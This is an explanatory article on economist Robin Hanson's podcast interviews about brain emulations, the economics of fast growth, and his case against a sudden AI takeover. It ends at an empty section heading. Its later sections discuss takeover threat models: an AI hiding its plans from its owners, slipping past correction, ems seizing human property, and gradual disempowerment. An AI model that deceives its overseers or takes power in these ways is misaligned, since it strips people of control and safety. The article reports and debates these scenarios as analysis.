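# Robin Hanson's podcast interviews on AI, ems and the future

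## Who is Robin Hanson, and where has he discussed AI on podcasts?

Robin Hanson is an American economist and an associate professor at George Mason University in Virginia. Unlike most economists, he has spent much of his career studying what the economy would look like if machines could do nearly every job. He thinks it would grow faster than it ever has. He also thinks the first machines to do this may be computer models of particular human brains, which he calls "ems". He doubts "foom", a scenario that worries many AI researchers, in which a single AI system improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world before others can react. He has argued for these views on podcasts since at least 2011, often to hosts with serious doubts.

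Hanson came to economics late, and the fullest account of how he got there is in Wiblin and Harris's *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (2018), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He started in engineering, switched to physics, and in 1984 took a master's degree in physics and philosophy of science at the University of Chicago. Then he read about artificial intelligence work in Silicon Valley, got "stars in my eyes", as he put it, and moved there. He worked at Lockheed and NASA for nine years, in a job that included AI. On the side he joined Xanadu, a group trying to build something like the World Wide Web before the Web existed. Xanadu kept adding features until Tim Berners-Lee released a much simpler version and won. Hanson concluded, a little ruefully, that forecasting the Web had done little good for the people who saw it coming.

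Hanson began a PhD in social science at Caltech at 34, with two small children, and finished it in 1997. He joined George Mason University's economics faculty two years later, according to the university's page *Robin D Hanson*. His own biographical page, *Robin D. Hanson*, also lists a research post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which he held until the institute closed in 2024. Unlike most economists, he has written AI software for a living, but that was between roughly 1984 and 1993, well before the neural networks behind today's systems.

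Hanson became known outside economics through two books. *The Age of Em* (2016) applies standard economics to a world full of brain emulations. *The Elephant in the Brain*, written with Kevin Simler, is about the motives people hide from themselves, and it accounts for a great many of his podcast appearances.

The argument over foom predates both books. In late 2008, Hanson debated it in a long series of blog posts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has since become the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. James Miller and Carl Shulman contributed guest posts. According to the foreword to the collected debate, the question was whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought they could, while Hanson expected progress to come from many places at once. They debated in person in 2011 but did not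 settle the question.

### What an em is

"Em" is short for emulation, and Hanson explains the idea with an analogy from ordinary computing. Suppose you want to move a program you like from an old computer to a new one. You could work out what the program does and write a new one. Or you could write an emulator, software that makes the new machine behave like the old one, and move the program across without understanding it. In a talk on his book, *The Age of Em*, Hanson proposes taking the second approach with a human brain.

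Three technologies would have to be good enough first:

- a scan of one particular brain, in fine enough spatial and chemical detail to show which cells of which types are where, and what each connects to
- a model of every type of brain cell, covering how it takes signals in, changes its internal state and sends signals out
- a lot of cheap, fast, parallel computing power

If the scan and the cell models are both accurate enough, combining them on the computers produces something that responds to any input as the original brain would. With eyes, ears, a mouth and hands, it could talk to you or do a job. You would have to persuade it that it was the copy, because its last memory would be of being a person about to go into a scanner. Hanson leaves aside whether it would be conscious, or would be *you*. He also assumes that nobody knows how to edit an em, so its owner can only copy it, erase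 it, switch it on or off, and change its speed.

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, June 2008), Hanson guessed that the computers and scanners needed for brain emulation would be ready within a few decades, and that the cell models might take longer. His best evidence of progress was the Blue Brain project, which by the end of 2006 had modelled about 10,000 neurons from a rat, while a human brain has about 86 billion. In *The Singularity and economic history* (2011), the physicist Steve Hsu called emulation the most plausible near-term route to AI, but added that it might well take more than 50 years even with enough raw computing power. Hanson replied in the comments that if cell models did come last, the transition would be "more disruptive". He didn't explain why, but presumably computers would already be cheap by then, so ems could go from impossible to plentiful almost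 at once, whereas a shortage of computing power would have made the first ones expensive and rare.

Lee (2011), in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, granted that ems would have huge economic effects but wrote that there is "no reason to think" anyone will ever copy a brain into working software. Hanson's general answer, in *Roberts On Robots*, is that brains consist of familiar physical parts whose local interactions scientists understand well, so a good enough model of the parts and their connections must reproduce what the whole does. If you accept that the brain is a physical system, this is hard to fault as an argument about what is possible in principle, but making a good enough model is the difficulty. The designers of the old computer in the analogy wrote a specification for it, and nobody has one for a neuron. Hanson concedes much of this when he says that ems will take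 longer the deeper into the cell a model has to go, though he puts even the worst case at roughly a century.

### Growth modes and the arithmetic of doubling

Hanson's argument for expecting something as dramatic as an em economy starts with the history of economic growth. He counts three "growth modes" in human history, which are long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. Foragers doubled their numbers about every quarter of a million years, farmers doubled theirs about every 900 or 1,000 years, and the industrial world doubles its output about every 15 years.

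The IEEE Spectrum article puts the number of human ancestors at about 10,000 two million years ago and about four million when farming began. That 400-fold increase is a little under nine doublings, or one every 230,000 years or so during the foraging era, though this estimate rests on very few data points. Each change of growth mode took less time than the economy had previously needed to double once. Hanson infers that growth could again jump to a much faster rate some time in the next century or so, over perhaps ten years or less.

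If output doubles every *T* years, it multiplies by 2^(1/*T*) in one year.

| Output doubles every | Doublings in a year | Output after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years (today) | 1/15 | 1.047 times as large (4.7% growth) |
| 2 months | 6 | 64 times as large |
| 1 month | 12 | 4,096 times as large |
| 2 weeks | 26 | about 67 million times as large |

Hanson has used different rows of that table at different times. In January 2011 he gave a doubling every two weeks, according to the episode summary in Roberts (2011), in *EconTalk Archives, 2011*. By February 2016, in Economic Rockstar's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em*, he gave a doubling every month, as he also does in his talk on the book. After one year, the two rates produce results that differ by a factor of about 16,000.

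The two-week figure goes back to *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the paper in which Hanson first fitted the modes to data. He took 54 estimates of world output since two million B.C., most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long, and tried two ways of joining exponential curves together. One was simply to add them up. The other, which he preferred, was a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

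C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the output of the old mode and the new one, and *a* sets how abruptly the new one takes over. At *a* = 1 the two outputs add, and a larger *a* makes the switch sharper. The best fit was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, a fairly sudden change, and 0.094 for industry, a very slow one. On this reading, the industrial transition is still going on, and the doubling time, now 15 years, is still falling toward an underlying 6.3 years. At each past change of mode, counting the step from growing animal brains to human foragers, the doubling time halved between 7.2 and 7.9 times. Halving 6.3 years that many times would give the next mode a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

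Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate", but it deserves some suspicion. The simpler model fitted the same data nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, and gave possible next doubling times ranging from under three weeks to four years. A four-year doubling time would mean growth of about 19% a year, which would be astonishing but far slower than the growth in the bottom row of the table. The preferred model also implies that growth should be speeding up now, toward 11% or 12% a year. Yet in 2008 Hanson wrote that growth from 1950 to 2003 had been relatively steady, with little sign of recent acceleration.

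The growth figures in the 2008 article are also inconsistent. Hanson wrote that past transitions had sped growth up by between 60 and 250 times, so a world economy doubling every 15 years would soon double in "a week to a month". But 15 years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks. Output would grow 16-fold in a year at the slower rate and about 100,000-fold at the faster one. Starting from the 6.3-year figure instead gives roughly a week to a month.

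The dates are even less certain. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as earlier human modes did, the preferred model puts the start of the next mode in 1976 or 1996, both before Hanson released the paper. The other model gives 1963, 2032 and 2066, and a comparison with the growth of animal brains gives 2162. (In 2008 he redid the brain comparison and got about 2075.) None of this refutes the general idea. Growth has jumped sharply at least twice, and it would be odd to feel sure that it can't do so again. But two or three past jumps are too few to show whether the next doubling time will be two weeks or four years.

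They also don't show what would cause it. Hanson's proposed cause is ems. He argues in the IEEE Spectrum article that no improvement confined to one sector would be enough, because each sector is a small part of the economy and the gains soon run into diminishing returns. Human labour is the exception. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, and while factories can make machines very quickly, extra machines are of limited use without extra people to work with them. Ems are workers that factories can make, and once labour can grow as fast as factory output, Hanson says, ordinary economic theory allows the whole economy to double in months or less. (Russ Roberts, his EconTalk host, resisted him most on what would happen to human wages.) Hanson says any machines that could do most important mental work as well as people do would be enough, so this step doesn't require copied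 brains.

He expects the em era to be short, perhaps a year or two. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* he asks what would follow if the next growth mode lasted about as many doublings as earlier ones, which was roughly seven to sixteen. At one doubling a month, it would end in about a year. He declines to say what comes next.

### The interviews

Hanson keeps a public list of his appearances, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, which runs to the autumn of 2023. Russ Roberts interviewed him on EconTalk about health in 2007, signalling in 2008 and the "technological singularity" on 3 January 2011. The 2011 interview lasted 97 minutes and was Roberts's longest episode in more than two years. More em interviews followed on The World Transformed that summer and on Singularity 1 on 1 in 2013, then dozens in 2016, when *The Age of Em* came out. Hanson was still discussing ems in July 2018, on Voices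 in AI's *A Conversation with Robin Hanson*, and a year later in the first 36 minutes of The Jim Rutt Show's *Decision Making and “The Age of Em”*.

Two well-known episodes from these years, easily mistaken for AI interviews, are mainly about other subjects. The 2018 80,000 Hours conversation is mostly about hidden motives in schools, medicine and charity, and about why good ideas for reforming institutions go unused. Dwarkesh Patel's August 2020 podcast interview, *The Long View*, covers signalling, social norms, academia, remote work and institutional reform, and its published timestamps list no segment on AI. The podcast that Hanson hosts with the philosopher Agnes Callard is similar. The first ten topics listed in his launch post, *Minds Almost Meeting*, include plagiarism, punishment, paternalism and prediction markets, but not AI.

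Interviewers were asking Hanson about AI risk well before it became a popular subject. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, Asya Bergal asked him whether the problem was worth working on yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* focused on forecasting methods and came out on 24 November 2022, six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

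Early in 2023, Yudkowsky said on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, that humanity was very likely doomed. People went looking for someone to argue the other side. Richard Hanania opens his write-up of his March interview with Hanson, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, by saying how taken aback he had been by Yudkowsky's appearance. Bankless had Hanson on in April, under the title "Why Eliezer Yudkowsky is Wrong". Hanson's list shows at least a dozen conversations about AI risk between mid-March and mid-May, eight of them in the first half of May. Several were with people who knew the subject well and had their own views on it, such as the AI-risk researchers Katja Grace and Roman Yampolskiy, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety.

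In 2024 he debated Liron Shapira on Doom Debates, a podcast about the danger that AI will destroy humanity. Since then he has more often discussed AI alongside his other interests. Closer To Truth's *Robin Hanson on the Age of AI and Large Language Models*, a 46-minute interview connected with the MindFest 2025 conference, also covers prediction markets, life elsewhere in the universe and machine consciousness. Steve Hsu interviewed him on Manifold in *Prediction Markets, the Future of Civilization, and Polymathy*. On The Trajectory, in a series about what kinds of minds ought to succeed humanity, he talked with Dan Faggella about AI successors and a newer worry of his, that the present world order will probably collapse and give way to a culture better at surviving.

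## What future does he describe for people, ems and AI descendants?

The em economy differs from ours mainly because workers become cheap to make. Training a human accountant takes more than twenty years and yields one accountant. Once somebody has made an em of a good accountant, anyone with the hardware can copy it like a large file, and the copy already knows the job. The supply of workers then depends on how many computers are available to run them.

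Hanson therefore predicts that wages will fall to the cost of running an em. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that human accountants earn $50 an hour, and the computer time, power and cooling for one em accountant cost $80 an hour. Nobody would run em accountants. If the running cost then falls to $40, an owner can hire out a copy for just under $50 an hour and make almost $10 in profit. The owner and its rivals keep adding copies, each of which lowers the wage a little, until it reaches $40. If the running cost later falls to $5, the wage does too. That is a subsistence wage for an em, just enough to keep it running, but a human accountant who needs $12 an hour for food and rent can't live on it.

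People would have to live on what they own. Suppose everyone's investments double every month, as Hanson expects the em economy to do, and each person spends $4,000 at the end of the month (the dollar figures are again invented). Someone who starts with $20,000 has $36,000 after one month and just over $1 million after six. Someone who starts with $3,000 has $2,000 after one month and nothing after two. Hanson writes in *The Age of Em* that humans could keep substantial wealth "as a group", but the group can get very rich while some of its members have nothing.

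Hanson advises people to own a bit of everything. In Info-Tech's *Robin Hanson*, an interview with Geoff Nielsen about ten years after the book, he said landowners could have protected themselves from the Industrial Revolution by buying into the new factories, but they mostly held on to their rural land and lost out.

### The argument with Russ Roberts

Roberts told EconTalk's listeners in January 2011 that all this might sound crazy but that Hanson made it sound plausible. Roberts still had two doubts, which Hanson later described on his blog.

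Hanson's premise is that a brain is only its physical parts. Roberts called that reductionist and said that not everyone accepts it. He said that, as a religious person, he could imagine "something that is not observable".

This objection weakens the economic argument less than it might seem to, because Roberts could be right about the soul and still be wrong about wages. If the unobservable something makes no difference to what a person does, an em without it would still do the accounts, and wages would fall just the same. If it does make a difference, emulations would go wrong visibly, and the first serious attempt to build one would show it.

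His other doubt was about wages. Hanson argued that the price of something usually falls when it rapidly gets cheaper to make and producers can easily make much more of it. He thought Roberts would accept this for computer memory. To show that it held for labour too, he imagined trillions of immigrants waiting just offshore, all willing to work for a dollar an hour. If everyone who wanted to come were let in, he said, wages would drop to a dollar an hour. Roberts replied that some workers would gain because their labour complements the newcomers', as when more bricklayers make architects busier. He added that there would be "all these complicated secondary effects". Hanson granted the complications but still thought wages would probably fall.

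One of Hanson's readers supported Roberts's view by pointing out that wages didn't drop much when machines took over from human muscle around 1900 or when computers took over clerical work in the 1980s. The reader also expected the proceeds to be shared through politics if robots ever became that productive.

Roberts's point about complements is the better of his two objections, but it fails against ems as Hanson defines them. An architect gains from cheap bricklayers only if they can't also work as architects, and an em can be a copy of an architect. The machines of 1900 and the 1980s took over some tasks and left people the rest, so the history supports Roberts for machines of that kind but is little guide to what happens once machines can do the rest too. His objection still holds for jobs where customers insist on a human being, for the period when ems are scarce, and for any AI that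 does some jobs well and others badly.

### Would it be a bad future?

Nikola Danaylov, who hosts Singularity 1 on 1, had moral objections. His first interview with Hanson, Singularity Weblog's *Robin Hanson*, carried the tagline that details matter and that getting them requires social science. By the second interview, he doubted the social science. In *Robin Hanson (part 2): Social Science or Extremist Politics in Disguise?!* (Danaylov, 2013), he called it by far the show's most vigorous debate and said he had rarely disagreed more with a guest. To explain why, he quoted John Maynard Keynes on how economists' ideas, right or wrong, rule the world. Presumably he feared that presenting a forecast of mass subsistence wages as plain economics would make people more willing to accept such wages. He interviewed Hanson again in 2016, the year the book came out.

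Danaylov was right that Hanson was defending the em world as well as predicting it. Hanson usually defends himself by saying that he describes what he expects, not necessarily what he wants. But he also told Nielsen that the book's world was "a pretty positive image" that other people took for a dystopia.

The most detailed criticism came from a friendlier critic, Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, who posted ten objections on the economics site Econlib in June 2016. Hanson answered them one by one in *Caplan on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, describing six as mainly complaints about his language. Some of them are, such as Caplan's objection to Hanson calling humans "marginalized" in a world where they own most of the wealth.

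Hanson assumes that ems behave as people do in similar situations, because they are copies of people. But he also says that owners would copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of people. Caplan asked why owners wouldn't pick the most robot-like humans, humble workaholics who never complain. If they did, most of what the book says about em society would be wrong. In *My Questions For Bryan* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes Caplan's estimate that at least 90% of the details are wrong.

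Caplan also asked why owners wouldn't use pain to motivate ems. Hanson argues in his book that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use it today, which suggests that it doesn't work well on skilled workers. Caplan answered that free workers would quit, but Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and fear of execution motivated them to build a bomb. This is a strong reply because Hanson's evidence comes entirely from workers who can leave. Whether em life is tolerable would depend a lot on whether ems can leave, which the economics of copying doesn't determine.

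Hanson defends subsistence partly by pointing out that nearly every animal that ever lived, and nearly every human until a few hundred years ago, lived at or near it. Caplan asked whether a middle-class American parent would feel better on hearing this about their child, and plainly they wouldn't. Hanson's more persuasive defence is that subsistence for an em just means paying for enough computing to keep running, so a poor em need not be hungry, sick or dirty. It could have interesting work, excellent entertainment and a comfortable retirement. Because most ems would be poor, poverty wouldn't carry the shame it does in a rich society.

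Caplan's objection to the growth forecast also matters here. He thought zoning, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would limit growth, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, a little slower than Hanson's 15-year doubling time implies, so doubling the rate would bring it to roughly 6%. At 6% a year, the person with $20,000 who became a millionaire in six months in the earlier example would instead be broke within six months, and would need about $800,000 to spend $4,000 a month indefinitely. If wages collapse and growth only doubles, a comfortable human retirement takes far more savings than most people have.

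### The dream time

Hanson thinks people find subsistence shocking because they live in an unusual period. The timestamps for his conversation with Nathan Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution list an early segment on why the present is a "dream time" and on the move back to a Malthusian world. Thomas Malthus argued that population grows until most people have just enough to live on. For the last couple of centuries output has grown faster than population, so people have become rich and can keep habits and beliefs that don't help them survive. Ems could end this period because they could multiply as fast as output grows.

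You can accept this account and be horrified by it. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes the blogger Scott Alexander agreeing that this is the dream time, when people are "unusually safe from multipolar traps", in which competition forces everyone to give up something they would all rather keep. Hanson sees the same period ahead, but says he isn't surprised that non-economists are so frightened of competition.

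He also has a precedent for growth that leaves people worse off, the start of farming. When Econlib (2011) recommended the EconTalk episode, a commenter wished Hanson had mentioned earlier that the first farmers seem to have been shorter and worse fed than the hunter-gatherers before them. Hanson emphasizes this in *Future Generations*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, his podcast with Agnes Callard. Farming brought longer hours, more disease, slavery and class inequality. A forager who could have foreseen this would have had good reason to refuse, and then nothing that came later would have happened. The example shows that a bad transition can lead to a good outcome, though it took thousands of years and the people who suffered through it never saw the benefits.

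### AI as descendants

Hanson's argument about values doesn't depend on ems. After spending most of an hour telling Hanania why AI was unlikely to kill everyone, he described what he called "my doom side", which is that if the world stays competitive, whatever wins will be quite different from us and will probably have different values. He expects artificial descendants, made in factories from explicit designs, to replace humans "relatively soon".

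One of his examples is how much people care about the future. A child carries half of each parent's genes, so evolution should have made people value resources for the next generation about half as much as resources for themselves, which is a discount of about 2.3% a year if a generation lasts 30 years. An investment fund has no such reason to discount. Hanson says funds would come to dominate the economy if the law let them reinvest everything forever, and he thinks legislators restricted what people can do in their wills to stop the dead from ruling the living. He expects minds that don't discount the future to win out eventually, whether or not through funds. He also expects minds that simply want to reproduce, unlike humans, who mostly want sex and status, which no longer lead to as many children as they once did.

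Hanson says none of this would be new. Our ancestors would be disgusted by our attitudes to religion, war and community, and he thinks we should expect to feel the same about our descendants. He told Callard about a thought experiment that illustrates how people readily accept the changes that led to them but resist future ones. It uses the transporter in *Star Trek*, which takes a person apart and builds a copy elsewhere. People about to step in split about evenly on whether the person who steps out will be them, but those who have just stepped out always say they are the person who went in.

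Caplan doubts that the past changes were all that large. Shakespeare's characters and the Roman historians make more sense to him than modern ones do, which he takes as evidence that human nature is largely constant. If he is right, Hanson has less history to extrapolate from. All of that history also happened in human brains. Hanson admitted to Callard that many people would accept any human culture, past or present, but still reject machine minds. He also conceded that a newly designed mind could change more than an em could, since human traits need not be deeply rooted in it. AI may therefore be a new case of an old problem, but it could easily be much worse than the earlier cases.

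Hanson thinks music, love and stories could survive, because competition produced them and they may go on being useful. Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, recounts a conversation in which a speaker called Katja worried about AIs that just want to make a profit, and Hanson replied that people already want that. His reply passes over the fact that people also want many other things. Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, names *The Age of Em* among the few attempts to think about a world of many AIs, and says people still have "no real clue" what such a world would be like.

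Hanania's condition was that whatever wins should be conscious, and Hanson thinks it would be. He argued that physics doesn't distinguish carbon from silicon in any way that could matter, so anything able to compute its own feelings probably has them. He was less sure when talking with Callard, and his list of the risks of competition included the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a rich future with nobody there to experience it.

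Hanson would rather rely on law to live alongside minds that don't share our values. He told Hanania that if you were choosing a foreign country to retire to, you would care more whether people there obeyed the law than whether they agreed with you. He thinks people who worry about AI risk treat AIs as alien outsiders and want too much control over what the future will value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds parts of this criticism implausible but says it points at "a real discomfort".

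### Duvenaud's reply

Hanson and Callard released an episode called "Alignment and Competition" on 17 May 2023. Two weeks later they released "AI Risk" with David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. In 2025 Duvenaud co-wrote a paper on what he and his colleagues call gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control because nobody needs them. This happens even if no single AI takes over and the AIs do exactly what their owners ask. It is the hardest argument for Hanson to answer because it is compatible with almost all of his claims.

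Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people would lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. He said that human control of states is already weak, and that North Koreans would have changed their government long ago if they had almost any say in it. In his view, Western states have treated their citizens well because they needed them as workers and soldiers. States will no longer have that reason if AI does the work and the fighting. Wiblin noted in his summary of the interview that liberal democracy appeared only around the time of the Industrial Revolution, which is probably no coincidence.

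Duvenaud also notes that aristocrats could see industry coming and still ended up with little of the new wealth, and that kings began by owning everything and became figureheads. Hanson tells nearly the same story about landowners and concludes that they should have diversified. But a diversified portfolio is a set of legal claims, so it protects its owner only as long as others honour those claims.

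Hanson argues that workers today could kill all the retirees and take their property, but don't, partly because doing so would wreck the legal and financial system that everyone else relies on. He hopes ems or AIs would leave humans alone for the same reason. But retirees also vote, and workers expect to retire one day, whereas Hanson concedes in the book that no em expects to become human. He also made a point against his own side in the comments under Caplan's review. A reader had suggested that humans would control the ems, and Hanson wrote that one should consider how much control stockholders have over public firms.

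Caplan tried to estimate the risk that ems would seize human property. Ems run so fast that they would live through millennia in one human year. If each em generation had just a 0.5% chance of seizing the property, he reckoned, the chance per human year would be about 40%, which corresponds to about 100 generations, or 2,500 years of em experience. With only 1,000 years, it would be about 18%. The 0.5% is a guess, and Caplan himself expected owners to select ems too docile to rebel. Still, his calculation shows why it's little comfort that retirees have been safe for a few human generations.

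Part of this disagreement is about what would count as a loss. Hanson told Nielsen that it would be "pretty bad" if AIs killed off humans. But he mainly wants civilisation to grow and to be full of creatures that find their lives about as meaningful as humans always have. Someone who wants that can be fairly calm about humans losing control, provided the property claims hold for long enough.

### Cultural drift

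Lately Hanson has worried more about human culture than about AI. He uses the term "cultural drift" for cultures changing in harmful directions because too little selection weeds out the bad changes. In *Future Generations*, he gave Callard an early version of the idea. For most of history, he said, separate societies had different norms, and the ones with bad norms lost wars or shrank. Now the world's elites talk to each other and settle on the same norms everywhere, so a bad norm can spread with no rival society to compare it against. His example was the pandemic, when he says almost the whole world followed one strategy and no country allowed trials that deliberately infected volunteers. This is overstated, since Sweden and China took very different approaches and Britain ran a small trial of that kind in 2021.

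Hanson is relaxed about descendants with strange values but worries about values drifting now, because he trusts change that has to survive competition and he thinks today's change mostly doesn't have to. Callard objected that competition had sent everyone to the same top schools and merged the elites in the first place, so she doubted that competition and world government were two separate paths. "Absolutely", Hanson said, and retreated to the more modest claim that people can still choose how far to go.

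He now fears, and perhaps even expects, that the em future will arrive later than he had hoped. His biggest worry, he told Info-Tech, is a world system competent enough to enforce rules that stop civilisation from growing. He gets there partly from the emptiness of the sky. If about 10^24 planets could have produced a civilisation visible from far away and none has, something must stop nearly all of them, and he calls that obstacle the Great Filter. Even if humanity has already passed most of it, and only a factor of 100 remains, the chance of getting through is 1%. An AI that killed everyone and then spread across the galaxy wouldn't explain the empty sky, because others would be able to see it. A stable world government that forbade expansion would. (This sits awkwardly with what he said on The Trajectory, where he expected the present world order to collapse, although one could follow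 the other.)

Hanson is most afraid of a government strong enough to stop AI competition, which many people who fear that competition might want. Even so, he told Callard that the world should "drift a little in that direction but go slowly", testing as it goes.

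## Why does he think a sudden AI takeover is unlikely?

Hanson may worry about world government, but he doesn't worry much about the sudden AI takeover that Yudkowsky is famous for warning about. When Hanania asked him in March 2023 how likely it was that Yudkowsky was completely right and everyone would soon be dead, he said less than 1%. Hanania asked whether it was also less than 0.1%, and Hanson didn't give a number.

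Hanson starts by arguing that foom would be very unusual compared with everything that has happened so far. The world is large and grows fairly steadily because many people each make small improvements. Foom requires one project, so small that hardly anyone has heard of it, to outpace the rest of the world. The system's goals also have to change along the way, from roughly what its owners wanted to something unrelated. Hanson told Hanania that his starting assumption is "that just doesn't happen", and that believers in foom have to overcome it.

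Hanson uses locomotives as an example of normal progress. Their speed and energy efficiency rose fairly smoothly, with an occasional jump, and he thinks nearly every technology improves this way. His explanation comes from the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, who pictured knowledge as a hierarchy from abstract to specific, with most of the useful knowledge near the specific end. Running a coal plant takes some thermodynamics, but mostly it takes knowledge of that plant's pipes and its people's schedules. A deep insight about intelligence would be near the abstract end and would help with almost everything, but such insights are rare, and people often can't use them until they also have the specifics. The ancient Greeks, for example, knew that steam could push things but couldn't build a useful engine.

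Hanania read aloud Hanson's short 2011 piece "The Betterness Explosion", in which somebody discovers a theory of betterness, uses it to get better at everything, including theories of betterness, and is soon able to rule the world. The story makes fun of treating "better", a word for what we like, as a single property that someone could increase. Hanson suspects that "intelligence" is partly a word of this kind, a summary of many separate abilities. When Hanania objected that a human really is more intelligent than an ant, Hanson asked how exactly a system would raise its own intelligence. People want to be smarter and Walmart's owners want the company to be richer, but both find it hard.

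Hanson often brings up Walmart because he thinks any large firm is already a superintelligence of sorts. A large firm can do far more than one person and can spend money on improving itself, but it improves slowly, and its competitors improve too.

He also doesn't think people have overlooked a much easier way to improve things. Investors put money wherever they expect the most improvement for the least cost, until the returns there fall to what they could earn elsewhere. If so, the growth we see is already about the best that people can get from using everything to improve everything else. This is a good argument against the existence of an obvious opportunity, but a weaker one against a method nobody has discovered yet, since investors can't compete away the returns on something they don't know about.

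Thinking faster wouldn't be enough either, in his view. Twice as many researchers wouldn't produce twice the economic growth, so researchers who ran at twice the speed wouldn't either. Much of innovation is trying things in the world, which is slow. Hanson thinks this is why stories about foom so often include nanotechnology, meaning machines that put each atom exactly where the designer wants it. Tank factories take years to build, so an AI that wins in a week would need a weapon that is tiny and quick to make, and it would have to design the first one by calculation alone.

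### Fast growth without a takeover

Hanson expects the whole economy to double every month, but he finds it implausible that a single AI system could suddenly outgrow everything else, a scenario known as "foom".

Suppose a project starts at a millionth the size of the world economy. If the rest of the world doesn't grow, the project needs about 20 doublings to catch up, so catching up in a week would mean doubling about every eight hours. Now suppose the project and the rest of the economy both double every month. After a year the economy is 4,096 times as large, but the project is still a millionth its size.

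Hanson expects something like the second case. He told Hanania that the largest innovations were the ones behind humans, farming and industry, which started the growth modes he describes, and that each let the whole world grow faster. None let "one tiny part of the world" grow much faster than the rest. He later said that small places sometimes outgrow the world for a while, but mostly by trading with it, and that they then decline.

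The phrase "the whole world" obscures how unevenly people shared in earlier growth modes. Farmers pushed foragers off most of the good land. Industry began in Britain, and within a century or so the countries that had industrialised early ruled many that hadn't. Hanson therefore has good evidence that no single firm or workshop has ever kept a new growth mode to itself, but much less reason to think that everyone will share in the next one.

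### Chimpanzees, genies and butlers

Hanania's best challenge compared humans with chimpanzees. Human society improves quickly while chimpanzee society hardly improves at all, and the obvious difference is that humans are smarter. Hanania asked why something much smarter than us wouldn't pull ahead in the same way. Hanson answered that some companies and industries already have smarter people than others, and that investors have allowed for this, so a hedge fund that bought shares in the smartest companies wouldn't beat other funds. That may well be true, but it doesn't address Hanania's question about a gap between species, because it only compares humans with each other.

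Hanania also wondered why people couldn't simply tell the AI what to do. He thought an AI clever enough to manipulate whole nations could surely understand "don't make us regret creating you". Hanson explained his opponents' view that an AI might take this instruction too literally. Hanania saw that it could then prevent regret by killing everyone, and Hanson added that it could also rearrange people's brains. Hanania then proposed giving the AI a 300-page book of instructions, which it would interpret as a wise judge would.

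Hanson compared instructing an AI to hiring a housekeeper. You don't need a perfect book of instructions, because you can correct the first few mistakes, and soon a few words are enough. You would need one if you could never speak to the housekeeper again. People who believe in foom think we will be in that position with AI because it will grow too fast for anyone to correct, but Hanson expects there will be time. He also expects many AIs. Yudkowsky's example of a dangerous order is to make an exact copy of a strawberry. An AI with a million equals would have to do this without annoying the others.

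Hanson doesn't accept that smarter AIs are automatically harder to control. Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting somebody you hire to act in your interest. He said they know of several things that make it worse, and the agent's intelligence isn't one of them. Most people would prefer a smart butler to a stupid one, even though the smart one could cheat them more cleverly. But butlers live among people about as smart as they are, who can catch them and take them to court, so the economics of hiring is little guide to an agent that nobody around it can check.

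When Hanania suggested that an AI might hide its plans for decades, Hanson asked where in a program that schedules cab rides this plotting would happen without the programmers seeing it. His objection works for software that people wrote line by line, but it is much less convincing for neural networks, which learn their behaviour in training and which even their makers only partly understand.

### The longer list on Bankless

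Hanson broke the scenario into smaller pieces in Bankless' *Eliezer is Wrong. We're NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* (2023), which came out on 17 April. For foom to happen as he understands Yudkowsky to mean it:

- somebody must set an AI the task of improving itself
- the method it finds must be one enormous lump of progress, when most progress comes in small steps
- the method must help with a very wide range of tasks
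- it must keep working over many orders of magnitude, perhaps ten, without running out
- the owners must fail to notice until the system can hide from them or fight them off
- the system must become an agent, with plans for its own future
- its goals must change radically

He later added that the system must grow more powerful than the rest of the world without developing internal conflicts, which human organisations never manage. Hanson complained that people who tell these stories simply assume AIs have no trouble coordinating.

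He found it especially implausible that the owners would fail to notice. The scenario assumes that the system starts out no better than many others, so anyone who spotted trouble early could use thousands of other AIs to deal with it. He also thought that few AIs would be agents. Most would do one job, and a program that plans car routes is unlikely to turn into an agent with its own goals. This argument is now dated, because the leading AI companies have since built general-purpose agents deliberately.

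One of the hosts again raised the example of humans, whom evolution selected for spreading their genes but who took over the planet and now want all sorts of other things. The host asked whether that is just what intelligence does. Hanson said the example was a reason to expect descendants with strange values, which he expects anyway. "What if change speeds up a lot?" he asked, so that a million years' worth arrives in a hundred. He said his forecast differed from Yudkowsky's less than the hosts might think. Yudkowsky expects very fast change, with one agent whose values change as much as possible and who ignores property rights. Hanson expects millions or billions of agents, whose values change a good deal but not completely, and who mostly keep to the law.

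Hanson did tell Bankless that a war between humans and robots was far more likely than a takeover by one AI. But he doubted that the sides would divide neatly into humans and robots, because political coalitions are unstable. People and AIs who are good with words might end up fighting people and AIs who are good with shapes. A host objected that humans would easily forget their own quarrels once a different species was using up the resources. That seems at least as plausible, and humans could lose such a war badly without a foom.

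Ten days earlier, Hanson had discussed property rights for AI and the fast-takeoff scenario with the software investor Logan Bartlett in The Logan Bartlett Show's *So AI Is Not Going to Kill Us All?* (2023). Liron Shapira recommended the interview the day it came out, though he put the chance of AI doom at 45%.

### The debate with Shapira

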